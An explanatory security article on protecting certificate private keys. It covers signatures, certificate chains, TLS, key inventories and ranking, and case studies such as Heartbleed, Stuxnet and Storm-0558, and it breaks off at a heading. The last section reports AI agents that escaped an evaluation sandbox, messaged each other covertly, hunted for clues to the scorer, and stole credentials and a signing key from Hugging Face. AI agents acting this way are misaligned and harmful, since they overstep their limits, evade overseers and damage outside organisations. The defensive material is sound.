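# Protecting certificate private keys from theft by advanced AI systems

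## What a certificate proves and why it depends on a secret key

A digital certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a named website, person, device or program. Browsers check one whenever they open a secure web page. Companies also use certificates to log staff and machines into internal systems, and software publishers use them to mark programs as their own. The public key in each certificate has a matching private key, a number that the owner has to keep secret. Anyone else who obtains that number can impersonate the owner and pass the checks that other computers run.

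People have been stealing private keys for decades, but AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks by running commands and using software tools) can now break into computer networks without human help. Knowing what a private key does, and when, helps in judging which protections will still work against these agents.

### Key pairs and signatures

A key pair is two linked numbers. The private key makes signatures, and the public key checks them. Deriving the public key from the private key is easy, but deriving the private key from the public key should be infeasible at the key sizes used in practice.

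RSA, one of the oldest signature methods and still a common one, can be worked by hand with small numbers. With the primes 3 and 11, the public key consists of their product, n = 33, and an exponent, e = 3. The owner keeps another exponent, d = 7, secret. The exponents are chosen so that their product, 3 × 7 = 21, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. As a result, raising a whole number below 33 to the power 7 and then raising the result to the power 3, keeping only the remainder on division by 33 each time, gives back the original number.

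Suppose the message is the number 4. To sign it, the owner computes 4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it using only the public numbers, 3 and 33, by computing 16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4. The remainder, 4, matches the message.

Suppose a thief learns that d = 7. The thief picks a message the owner never saw, say 5, and computes 5⁷ = 78,125, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 33. A checker computes 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, and accepts the signature. The owner would also have produced 14, so the checker cannot tell which of them signed. Someone who does not know d and guesses 10 as the signature fails, because 10³ = 1,000 leaves a remainder of 10, not 5.

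So a signature shows only that whoever made it knew d or could use it. Anyone who relies on the signature is assuming that the signer was the key's owner, and that assumption is only as reliable as the key's protection.

Real RSA keys typically have a modulus n of more than 600 decimal digits, and real systems sign a padded hash (a short fingerprint) of the message rather than the message itself. Many websites have moved to elliptic-curve signatures, which use different arithmetic but also depend on one secret number.

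### Tying a key to a name

A public key does not identify its owner, so a certificate links the key to a name. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008), the standard known as RFC 5280, defines a certificate as a body, an identifier for the signature algorithm, and a signature over the body. The body contains the subject's name and public key, the issuer's name, a serial number, start and end dates, and usually some extensions that limit what the key is for. The issuer is a certificate authority (CA), an organisation or internal service whose signature others accept.

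Before signing, the CA is supposed to check that the key belongs to the named subject, but the rigor of this check varies. Cooper and colleagues allow the CA to use a challenge that only the holder of the private key can answer, or to rely on the subject's own assertion. Either way, the CA vouches only for the match between key and name at the time of issue. The certificate is not evidence of who holds the private key today, because it stays the same if someone later copies the key. The CA can revoke a certificate before it expires, but only after someone has noticed and reported the problem.

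Certificates are also public. A site sends its certificate to every visitor, and Cooper and colleagues state that certificates don't need to be kept secret and can travel over untrusted networks. Having a copy of a bank's certificate therefore proves nothing, because everyone who has visited the bank's website has one.

That leaves the question of how a browser knows the CA's public key. A browser or operating system comes with a limited list of CA keys that it accepts from the start, and a chain of certificates connects one of those to everything else. Take a shop at shop.example. The shop's certificate bears the signature of an intermediate CA. The intermediate CA's own certificate bears the signature of a root CA, and the root's public key is already on the browser's list. The browser works down from the root:

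1. With the root's public key, it checks the signature on the intermediate CA's certificate.
2. From that certificate it takes the intermediate CA's public key, and with this it checks the signature on the shop's certificate.
3. From the shop's certificate it takes the shop's public key, which it can now connect to the name shop.example.

At each link, the issuer's name must match the subject of the certificate above, and the current date must fall within the validity period. The standard also requires that the certificate has not been revoked. An extension marks whether a certificate belongs to a CA, so the shop cannot use its own key to issue certificates to others.

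A root certificate is usually signed only with its own key, so the signature doesn't prove who owns that key. The browser accepts the root key because it came with the software, through what Cooper and colleagues call a "trustworthy out-of-band procedure". Whoever maintains the list of accepted roots decides which ones to include as a matter of policy.

The shop's name therefore depends on at least three private keys, and they are not equally valuable. A thief who has the shop's key can pose as the shop, but one who has a CA's key can issue new certificates for other names too, within any limits set by the CA's own certificate. Relying parties (whoever checks a certificate and acts on it) will accept those certificates. Cooper and colleagues write that the compromise of a CA's signing key "may have a catastrophic effect".

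### One TLS connection, step by step

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol behind the "https" in web addresses. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2018) specified the current version as RFC 8446. In July 2026, RFC 9846 (Rescorla, 2026), a minor and backward-compatible revision with the same title, replaced it. Both describe the same handshake, the opening exchange of messages, which goes as follows in an ordinary first visit to a website.

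1. The client (here the browser) sends a ClientHello. This contains a fresh random number, the protocol versions and ciphers that the client supports, and a "key share", which is the public half of a temporary key pair that the client has just made.
2. The server answers with a ServerHello, which contains its choices and a key share from a temporary pair of its own. Each side combines its own temporary secret with the other side's key share, and both arrive at the same shared secret. A listener who saw both messages cannot compute it. Both sides encrypt everything from here on.
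3. The server sends its remaining settings and, on systems where visitors must also identify themselves, a request for a client certificate.
4. The server sends its certificate, followed by the intermediate certificates of the chain.
5. The server sends a message called CertificateVerify. It takes a hash of the whole conversation so far and signs it with the private key that belongs to the certificate.
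6. The server sends a Finished message, a checksum over the handshake computed with a key derived from the shared secret.
7. The client checks the chain, the signature and the checksum, and sends a Finished message of its own. The web page and everything else then travel under keys derived from the shared secret.

The server uses the certificate's private key only in step 5. Until then, the client has an encrypted connection but has not verified who is at the other end. An attacker on the network between browser and shop could easily carry out steps 1 to 4, since the shop's certificate is public and anyone can generate temporary keys. Without the private key, the attacker cannot complete step 5, and the client has to end the connection.

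The signed data consist of 64 space characters, the fixed label "TLS 1.3, server CertificateVerify", a zero byte, and the hash of the conversation. The spaces block an attack on older versions of TLS, in which an attacker could get the server to sign a message whose opening the attacker had chosen. The label keeps a signature made for one purpose from being used for another. Because the hash covers the client's fresh random number and both key shares, a signature recorded from one connection is not valid in any other. An impostor therefore needs a new signature for each handshake, which requires either the key or continuing access to something that will sign with it.

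Resumed sessions are an exception to "each new handshake". After a full handshake, the server can give the client a ticket, and on the next visit the two sides can resume from the secret behind it without the server sending a certificate or making a signature. Rescorla caps the life of a ticket at seven days, but notes that a server could in principle extend the life of the original secret indefinitely by issuing new tickets, and recommends that implementations limit the total. An impostor who has used a stolen key to complete one full handshake with a victim could therefore keep resuming that session without using the key again, and the victim's software would receive no new certificate to check.

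### Other places where the same secret does the work

Web servers are the most visible users of certificates and perhaps not the most important ones to defend.

Client certificates let a client prove its identity to a server. When the server asks, the client sends its certificate and a CertificateVerify signature, with "client" in the label where the server's has "server". Many companies log in staff laptops and internal services this way. A thief who copies the client's key can log in as that laptop or service. *Steal or Forge Authentication Certificates* (2022), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of intruders' techniques, points out that resetting the user's password does not help, because the certificate still works as a credential for as long as it is valid.

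In code signing, a software publisher signs a hash of a program, and the operating system checks the signature before it installs or runs the program. The publisher signs once, and millions of machines may check that signature over the following years. Someone who steals the publisher's private key can sign malicious software that installs as if the publisher had released it.

SSH is the usual protocol for administering servers remotely. An SSH certificate has a simpler format than a web certificate and doesn't use a long chain. An internal CA signs a user's public key together with an expiry time and the account names the key is valid for, and administrators configure each server to accept that CA. To log in, the user's machine signs data specific to the session with the user's private key. A thief who has that key can log in to the user's accounts until the certificate expires. A thief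 who has the CA's private key can sign a certificate for any account on any server that accepts the CA.

Signed login tokens let an employee log in once and use many services. An identity service checks the employee's password and second factor, then uses a token-signing key to sign a short statement giving the employee's name and an expiry time. Other services accept this statement because the signature is valid. Someone who steals the key can impersonate employees without their passwords or second factors, because the other services receive only the signed token.

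### What a thief gains and does not gain

In each of these cases, the stolen key lets the thief impersonate someone else and pass the relying party's checks, even when those checks are done properly. On the web, the thief also needs a way to get between the victim and the real site, for instance by controlling a network on the route or tampering with the system that turns names into addresses. TLS is designed to withstand an attacker with that kind of control, but it no longer does once the server's key is stolen. Rescorla states that TLS gives no security for handshakes that take place after the other party's long-term key is compromised.

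In the handshake, the certificate's key signs, and temporary keys produce the secret that encrypts the traffic. If both sides erase the temporary keys and the session keys afterwards, someone who recorded last year's connections and steals the certificate's key today still cannot read them. Cryptographers call this property forward secrecy. Older versions of TLS also allowed a method without it, in which the client encrypted a secret to the public key in the server's certificate. A thief could then decrypt years of recorded traffic with one stolen key. TLS 1.3 removed that method, but connections from older clients remain at risk if the server still accepts it.

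The key alone also doesn't let a thief listen in quietly on future connections if those connections use fresh temporary keys. The thief has to intercept each connection and impersonate the server, which is more work and gives defenders a chance to notice.

Resumed sessions that skip the temporary keys lack forward secrecy, and clients should assume that "early data", which a returning client sends in its first message, lacks it too. The secret behind the session ticket protects both, rather than the certificate's key. But an intruder who can read the certificate's key from a server's disk or memory may well find the keys that protect tickets there too. Forward secrecy is also a property of the TLS handshake, not of certificates in general, so where people use a certificate's key pair to encrypt stored email, a thief who takes the private key can read the old mail as well.

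### Theft, misuse and computation

An owner can lose the protection of a key in three ways, and the toy example is enough to tell them apart.

Key theft means copying the key from where it is kept, such as a file, a backup or a computer's memory. The intruder can then sign with it anywhere, at any time, even after being removed from the owner's network. The owner can stop this only by replacing the key and getting relying parties to reject the old certificate.

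Key misuse is making the key sign for the intruder without copying it. The intruder sends 5 to the owner's machine, gets 14 back, and never learns that d is 7. The relying party sees only the 14, so it is no better off than if the key had been stolen. Unlike someone who has stolen the key, however, the intruder needs continuing access, and each signature passes through a system that the owner could be watching. Misuse remains possible even when the owner keeps the key in hardware that signs on request but does not release it. CAs are exposed to a version of this because their ordinary business is signing what applicants send them. MITRE ATT&CK records that APT29, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence, impersonated administrators by abusing badly configured settings for issuing certificates. A CA's key can sign such certificates without leaving the CA.

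Key recovery by computation means calculating the private key from the public key, a collection of signatures, or physical leakage such as the time a device takes to sign. With n = 33, anyone can do it from the public key by factoring 33 into 3 and 11, computing (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, and finding the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. When the public key is enough, the attacker never touches the owner's systems, so guarding them doesn't help. The defence depends on the algorithm, the size of the key and the quality of the random numbers used to generate it.

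### Three kinds of intruder

The AI system on the other side can also stand in different relations to the key's owner.

An attacker may use an AI agent as a tool, as when a criminal group directs one to attack a company and tells it what to steal. The motives are then familiar human ones, but the agent changes the speed and cost of the attack and the number of targets one person can work on at once.

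An AI agent may attack an organisation without being instructed to. During internal tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the intrusion from the victim's side. OpenAI describes the actions as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. In a cyber test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents also went beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes that incident as "one of several across the sector". For such an agent, a private key is a means to finish an unrelated task, so considering who would want to attack an organisation is a poor way to predict whether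 the agent will attack it.

An AI system may also already have legitimate access. A company that lets an agent release software or manage servers has often let it request signatures too, and sometimes read the files where keys are stored. The agent doesn't need to break in, so there is no break-in to detect. Misuse is a more likely danger here than theft, because requesting signatures is part of the agent's job and an improper request looks much like a proper one.

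These cases can overlap. An outside attacker can plant instructions in a document that an inside agent will read, and the agent is then both directed by an attacker and legitimately present. It still helps to ask separately whether a protection depends on what the intruder is after and whether it depends on keeping the intruder out.

By late 2026 the second kind of dependence looks weak. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model AISI found able to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a much harder simulated network, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models compromised it in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards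 against cyber misuse, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped AISI design its harder test networks, stated its conclusion in the title of *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Someone guarding a private key should plan for an intruder that has already reached a neighbouring machine on the network.

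## Finding the keys, and ranking them by the damage a thief could do

Owners can guard only the copies of a key that they know about, and copies end up in unexpected places. Ferry, Valadon and colleagues (2026), in *Private Key Leaks in the Wild*, counted close to 430,000 unencrypted private keys that people published during 2025 on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) puts the year's total for secrets of all types, including passwords, at 28.65 million, 34% more than in 2024. These counts cover only secrets that anyone on the internet could read, and an AI agent that has reached a company's internal network can search its private files as well.

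### Where keys lie exposed

Most keys that thieves copy are in files. A web server needs its key every time it starts, so an administrator usually leaves it on the disk where the server software can read it. MITRE ATT&CK's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020) lists the usual places: files with recognisable extensions, standard folders, the Windows certificate store, and routers that let an administrator export their keys. A passphrase on the file helps, but an intruder may record the passphrase as someone types it, or copy the file and guess the passphrase offline. Sometimes the key file is in a folder that the web server makes public. *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a scanner that searches websites for private keys while posing as the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic's Claude and others.

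Environment variables are settings that an operating system passes to a program when the program starts. Developers store keys there instead of in the code. But any program that the first one launches normally inherits the same settings, and crash reports often include them. An AI coding agent running in the same session can usually read them too.

A build pipeline is the automated system that turns source code into finished software. It often signs the result, so it holds a signing key or has permission to use one. It also runs a lot of code that outsiders wrote. In 2026, according to MITRE ATT&CK, malware from a criminal group called TeamPCP searched victims' machines for TLS and SSH keys. The group had tampered with security scanners that many pipelines run.

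Pipelines also copy keys into their products. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns and Decker, 2023) examined 337,171 images from Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software packages, and images from 8,076 other registries. It found secrets in 8.5% of the images, including 52,107 private keys.

### A key inside an installer

In March 2026 the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 shipped a private key to its customers in the installer for Security Claw, an AI assistant that runs on the user's computer and sends its questions to Qihoo's servers. DomainTools' *Exposure of TLS Private Key for Myclaw 360* (2026) confirmed that the key was genuine by comparing its modulus (the number n in RSA) with the one in the certificate.

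The certificate was a wildcard, so it covered every server name under myclaw.360.cn. A thief who could also redirect a customer's traffic could have posed as any of those servers, read the customer's prompts and changed the assistant's answers. If the product fetched updates from the same servers, the thief might have sent malicious ones. DomainTools thinks the most likely cause was a packaging step that accidentally included a file from the build folder.

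Qihoo had a new certificate with a new key by 16 March, four days after the start date on the old one, but the old certificate was not due to expire until 12 April 2027. Anyone who had kept the installer could keep using the old key unless the CA revoked the certificate and the customer's software checked for revocation.

### Keys in memory: the Heartbleed bug

Ordinary server software has to load a key into the computer's memory before signing with it, even if the key file is well guarded. A flaw disclosed in April 2014 let strangers read parts of that memory over the internet. It was in OpenSSL, the library that handled TLS for the most popular web servers. One side of a connection could send a short "heartbeat" message, and the other side would echo it to show that the connection was alive. OpenSSL did not check the message length that the sender stated. A sender who overstated it got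 back up to 64 kilobytes of whatever was next to the message in memory, and could repeat the request as often as they liked.

*The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, estimates that 24% to 55% of the secure sites among the million most popular were vulnerable. The faulty version had circulated for two years. Engineers at the security firm Codenomicon, one of the bug's two independent discoverers, attacked their own servers and obtained the private keys for their certificates. Their account, *The Heartbleed Bug*, states that the attack leaves nothing abnormal in the logs.

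Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for a very large number of sites, at first doubted that an attacker could get keys this way, so it set up a vulnerable server and invited the public to try. Cloudflare's *Answering the Critical Question* (2014) opens with a correction saying that two people had succeeded within about nine hours. According to Sullivan's *The Results of the CloudFlare Challenge*, Fedor Indutny, a software engineer, finished first after sending at least 2.5 million requests. Ilkka Mattila of Finland's national cyber security centre finished 50 minutes later with around 100,000, and two more people succeeded the next morning. The challenge proved that the theft was possible, but we can't tell from it how easy the theft was on a typical server. Cloudflare had restarted its server during the contest, and Sullivan thinks this may have left the key in a readable part of memory.

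No one knows whether anyone stole keys before the Heartbleed bug became public. Durumeric and colleagues looked at traffic recorded at four sites, a small sample, and found no attempts to exploit the bug before then but attempts from almost 700 sources afterwards. Cloudflare advised everyone to replace their keys, but most of the sites that were slower to fix the bug had not done so a month later.

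### The inventory, step by step

The inventory needs one line per key, and a hash of the public key is a good label. The hash is the same wherever the key is used, so it links the results of different searches without anyone copying the private key into the inventory.

1. Search the certificate logs. Public CAs record the certificates they issue in Certificate Transparency logs, which anyone can read and nobody can quietly edit. Searching for the organisation's domain names brings up its public certificates, including those that a forgotten team or supplier ordered. It does not bring up much else. Ferry and colleagues compared 945,560 leaked private keys with Google's copy of the logs and found certificates for only 4.5% of them. Many of the others were for SSH, private networks, login tokens or tests. The logs also omit most certificates from internal CAs, and they give no clue to where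 a private key is. Counting certificates is a poor way to count keys, since one leaked key was behind 4,614 certificates over three years.

2. Scan the network. Connect to every address the organisation owns and note which certificate or SSH key comes back. This finds a great deal that the logs omit. For the keys in their container images, Dahlmanns and Decker found 1,060 certificates from public CAs but 275,269 machines using the leaked keys for TLS or SSH. A scan misses machines that are switched off or behind a firewall, and it misses keys that never answer a connection, such as those for signing code and login tokens. It can also fail without anyone noticing. Durumeric and colleagues discovered that their scanner had been recording "safe" whenever a test timed out, which gave a wrong result for between 6.5% and 10.5% of hosts. "No answer" needs its own entry.

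3. Search code and build systems. This means every repository (a store of code with all its past versions), the settings of each build pipeline, container images, and finished installers before they go out. Past versions matter because deleting a key from today's code leaves it in yesterday's. The search misses encrypted keys, and it misses repositories that belong to somebody else. In May 2026 KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a contractor for CISA, the US government's own cyber security agency, had been keeping the agency's cloud keys and passwords in a public GitHub repository called "Private-CISA" since November 2025. The contractor had switched off the GitHub setting that blocks people from publishing secrets. A search of CISA's own repositories would not have found it, and an outside researcher did.

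4. List what is in the cloud key stores. Cloud providers offer services that keep keys and sign on request. The inventory should record which people, programs and AI agents have permission to use each key, since any of them could misuse it. This step misses cloud accounts that staff opened on their own. It also misses any copy that someone made before the key went into the store.

5. Search the backups. Old disk images, snapshots of virtual machines and crash dumps (copies of memory that a system saves when it fails) can all contain keys. An administrator may have deleted a key from a server last year, and it may still be in the backup and still valid. Nobody can search an encrypted backup without its password, and copies on retired laptops or at suppliers are out of reach altogether.

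It then helps to list the public keys that the organisation's systems accept. These are in the root lists on its computers, the settings of its SSH servers, and the configuration of every application that accepts login tokens. If a system accepts a key and nobody knows where the matching private key is, someone else may have it. The finished inventory would be very useful to a thief, so few people, and even fewer agents, should be able to read it.

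### The ranking

The damage from a stolen key depends mostly on who the thief can impersonate and for how long, and also on whether anyone could notice. The table ranks the usual types of key by these factors. A "workload" key belongs to a program that logs in to other programs.

| Key | What a thief could impersonate | How long the key stays accepted | Who would notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
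| Root CA | Any name, through new CAs of the thief's own making | Often decades, until someone removes the root from every device | For a public root, people who watch the certificate logs; for an internal one, perhaps nobody |
| Issuing CA | Any name within the limits set in its certificate | Usually years, until expiry or revocation | The same log watchers; an internal CA has no record of what a thief signs elsewhere |
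| Token-signing | Every account on every service that accepts its tokens | Until the services drop the key, which may have no expiry date | A customer who studies access logs, or a provider that compares tokens in use with tokens it issued |
| Code-signing | The publisher, on every computer that trusts it | Until expiry or revocation for new signatures, and often longer for programs that already have one | Researchers who come across signed malware |
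| Server | The sites named in the certificate, to visitors whose traffic the thief can redirect | Up to 200 days for new public web certificates, or longer if the owner renews with the same key | Rarely anyone, since browsers show no warning |
| Workload | One program, with all its permissions | Minutes to years, depending on the CA's settings | The owner of the other program, if the login comes from an unfamiliar machine |
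| User | One person, who may be an administrator | Until expiry or revocation, often about a year | The user or the security team, if the login looks odd |

The 200-day limit took effect in March 2026, and Ferry and colleagues give the schedule for shorter limits. MITRE ATT&CK advises treating CA servers as some of an organisation's most sensitive systems. This guards against misuse as well as theft, as when an intruder got the Dutch CA DigiNotar itself to sign false certificates in 2011.

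The table's order is a default. A bank's server key probably matters more than a code-signing key for a program with 50 users, and a workload key can rank near the top if its program has access to everything. The keys in the two cases below come from the middle of the table, and in both cases the "how long" column turned out worse than the owner had reason to expect.

### Stuxnet and the driver-signing keys

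Stuxnet was a worm that spread between Windows computers to find and sabotage industrial control equipment, most likely in Iran. It installed drivers, programs that run with the operating system's privileges. Windows users and antivirus products tend to distrust unsigned drivers. The June 2009 sample, the earliest in Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, had no signed drivers. By 25 January 2010, the attackers had a driver with a valid signature from Realtek, a large Taiwanese hardware maker.

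A Belarusian antivirus firm reported the worm on 17 June. VeriSign, the CA, revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July, nearly six months after the attackers had first used it. By then the certificate had expired, according to Softpedia's *New Stuxnet Related Malware Signed Using Certificate from JMicron*. The next day, the security firm ESET found a new driver signed with a certificate from another Taiwanese company, JMicron. Bureau (2010), in *Win32/Stuxnet Signed Binaries*, noted that the driver had been compiled on 14 July, so the attackers were still at work after the worm had become public. VeriSign revoked the JMicron certificate on 22 July, which F-Secure noted would otherwise have been valid for another two years.

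*A few facts about Win32/Stuxnet CVE-2010-2568* (Goretsky, 2010) showed that JMicron's genuine drivers used the same certificate as the malware, which ruled out the possibility that someone had tricked a CA into issuing one in JMicron's name. How the thieves got the keys is still unknown. Both companies had offices in the Hsinchu Science Park, and Symantec suggested that someone might have walked into the buildings. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions* suggested an insider or malware that collects keys as possible explanations. Bureau thought that the attackers might have bought the keys from another thief.

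Kaspersky explained that revoking the certificate only stopped the attackers from signing new drivers, and that Windows would still load the existing malicious ones without any warning. This was because genuine drivers had been signed with the same certificate. Before VeriSign revoked it, Kaspersky had written that nobody could withdraw the certificate of so big a manufacturer, because too much legitimate software would stop working. Windows continued to accept drivers that were already signed, which kept customers' hardware working but also let Stuxnet keep running. Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by the end of September.

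The second key seems to have mattered much less than the first. When Kaspersky did its count, it had detected the JMicron-signed driver only twice, while its lists included 124 harmless programs signed with the same certificate.

### Storm-0558 and the key from 2016

Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for an espionage group with ties to the Chinese government. In May and June 2023 it read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts, using login tokens it had signed with a Microsoft key. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to investigate major incidents.

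Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, and had planned to retire it in March 2021. It had automated rotation (replacing each key with a new one) for business accounts, but staff still rotated the consumer keys by hand, and not often. After the manual process contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped rotating the consumer keys altogether. It had no automatic alert about the age of active keys, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

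Even so, a consumer key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. But Microsoft had published a single list of active signing keys for both systems, at customers' request, and had not properly updated the software that developers used to check tokens. For some applications, including email, that software accepted either type of key. The stolen key therefore worked on essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world. Ranking Microsoft's keys by their intended use would have put this one far too low.

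The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June its analysts saw odd access to its mail. The next day they got alerts from their own rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which looked for unusual programs opening mailboxes. The rule had given false alarms before, and the activity could have passed for normal, but the analysts looked into it and called Microsoft. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. The Commerce Department didn't have that licence, so when Microsoft told it a week later that it was also a victim, it could not look back at what the intruders had done.

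Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or infected devices. It didn't work out until 26 June that the tokens were signed with the 2016 key and that its own login system had never issued them. After Microsoft invalidated the key, no legitimate system was signing with it any more, so every signature it found was the intruder's, and it could use them to trace the victims.

No one has established how Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 theories, including a quantum computer that could break the cryptography and an insider who copied the key when it was made. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump. It soon realised that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but it did not correct the announcement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. The same group had entered Microsoft's corporate network in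 2021 through an engineer at a company Microsoft had bought. Microsoft suspects that the two incidents are connected but has no direct evidence. Learning how a key leaked could take a very long time, so it is risky to put off replacing the key until the cause is known.

### A worked ranking

Larkfield is a fictional company that makes booking software for 2,000 clinics. It has 300 staff and 1,200 computers and servers on its office network. Between them, the clinics have 40,000 users and 10,000 PCs that run Larkfield's program. The booking service is on a separate network and does not accept certificates from the office CA.

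For each key, an engineer estimates how many accounts or machines a thief could reach, and how many days the thief would have until the key expires or somebody notices the theft and gets the key rejected, whichever comes first. Multiplying the two numbers gives a rough score.

| Key | Accounts or machines within reach | Days usable | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Login-token key | 40,300 | 60 | 2,418,000 |
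| Backup program's key | 40,000 | 30 | 1,200,000 |
| Office root CA | 1,500 | 365 | 547,500 |
| Office issuing CA | 1,500 | 365 | 547,500 |
| Code-signing key | 10,000 | 30 | 300,000 |
| Administrator's laptop key | 1,500 | 90 | 135,000 |
| Web server key | 400 | 100 | 40,000 |
| Ordinary laptop key | 1 | 90 | 90 |

The backup program's key comes second, although it is only a workload key, because the program can read every clinic user's records. The web server key scores low because the engineer assumes a thief could redirect the traffic of only 1% of users. The two CA keys tie, but Larkfield would put the root first because replacing it means changing the settings on all 1,200 machines.

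The day counts are guesses, and part of the ranking depends on them. If Larkfield could spot forged login tokens in 30 days instead of 60, the score for that key would fall to 1,209,000, almost the same as the backup program's.

The engineer then checks which keys the booking service actually accepts and finds one more, a 2019 token-signing key from a test system. Because the live service accepts it, the key opens 40,300 accounts, not just the 20 test accounts it was meant to open. Nobody monitors the key, so the engineer assumes a thief could use it for a full year. That gives it a score of 14,709,500, about six times that of the next key. Counting only the test accounts would have given a score of 7,300.

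This ranking assumes a thief who works through accounts at a human pace. An AI agent might try all 40,300 accounts on the first day. The number of days would then hardly matter, and it would be better to rank the keys by reach, which would move the code-signing key above both CA keys. The test key would still be among the top keys, and removing it from the list of accepted keys should take a few minutes, so Larkfield should do that first.

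## What AI systems have done with keys and credentials

In July 2026 a group of AI agents stole a token-signing key from Hugging Face and used it to forge login tokens. This is the best-documented theft of a key by AI systems, because the company that ran the agents and the company they attacked both published long accounts. Criminals have also used agents to steal credentials (anything a computer accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, token or private key). Much less is public about those cases, and it is often unclear how many of the stolen credentials were private keys.

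### Four and a half days in July

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could attack software. In ExploitGym, an agent has to turn a specified flaw in a program into a working attack, and prove it by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which took most of the actions described below, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. On 8 July, some of the agents got out of the test environment and reached the public internet.

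OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave each other messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research over six days at OpenAI's offices. The numbers are approximate because the investigators had to rely on AI tools they call "often-unreliable" for much of the reading.

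Hugging Face recovered 17,613 of the agents' actions, dating from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's own systems. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the actions (44%) took place on Saturday 11 July. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed.

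The two investigations disagree about what the agents were looking for. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a summary according to which Hugging Face thinks they were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mostly looking for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked. METR's evidence is more direct, because it had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

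### One credential after another

The agents began with credentials that people had left in public. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board for the other agents. The next day the agents uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to return its own settings, which contained more credentials. The table lists the main credentials in rough order. A cluster is a group of servers that software manages as one.

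| What the agents got | Where it was | What it opened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 user credentials | A public dataset | Accounts that could upload data |
| Cloud keys and a database password | The settings of a program that processed datasets | An internal database, which the agents read but did not change |
| A server's own cloud identity | A service that the cloud provider runs for each server | The cluster, as if the agents were that server |
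| Tokens valid for 24 hours | The cluster issued them on request | The broader permissions of a storage program |
| 136 keys | One entry in the cluster's store of secrets | The next two credentials, among others |
| A key to the company's private network | Among the 136 | 181 enrolments of devices that the agents controlled |
| A shared connector credential | Among the 136 | Administrator rights on several clusters |
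| A token-signing key | The cluster's store of secrets | Valid identity tokens of the agents' own making |

The 24-hour tokens are an example of misuse, since the cluster signed them for the agents and kept its key. Most of the other entries in the table are plain reads. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) divides the intrusion into twelve steps and counts ten of them as reads. That count is slightly too high, because it includes uploading the dataset and running code on a server. But Delinea, which sells identity-security products, is right that the agents never had to defeat a login check, because they presented credentials that the systems were built to accept.

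The entry with 136 keys caused the most damage. Anyone with permission to read it got all 136, because the keys weren't protected separately.

One of the 136 belonged to a connector, a program through which Hugging Face's staff and software reached its clusters. Hugging Face had given the connector a single credential for all the clusters and had mistakenly put it in a group with unlimited rights. At 22:43 UTC on 11 July, the agents used this credential and became administrators of two clusters within one second. Accounts differ on how far they went after that. Delinea, working from Hugging Face's timeline, says the agents reached most of the clusters with the same setting. OpenAI describes a list of about 54 destinations and says the agents gained administrator-level access to one connected cluster and started a highly privileged program in another. A separate credential for each cluster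 would have helped only if Hugging Face had also stored those credentials in separate places.

The agents did not use this access to destroy anything, but an attacker who wanted to do harm would have had the same access. Adrien Carreira, one of the engineers who wrote Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that the agents ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. They changed a private code repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products.

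### The stolen signing key

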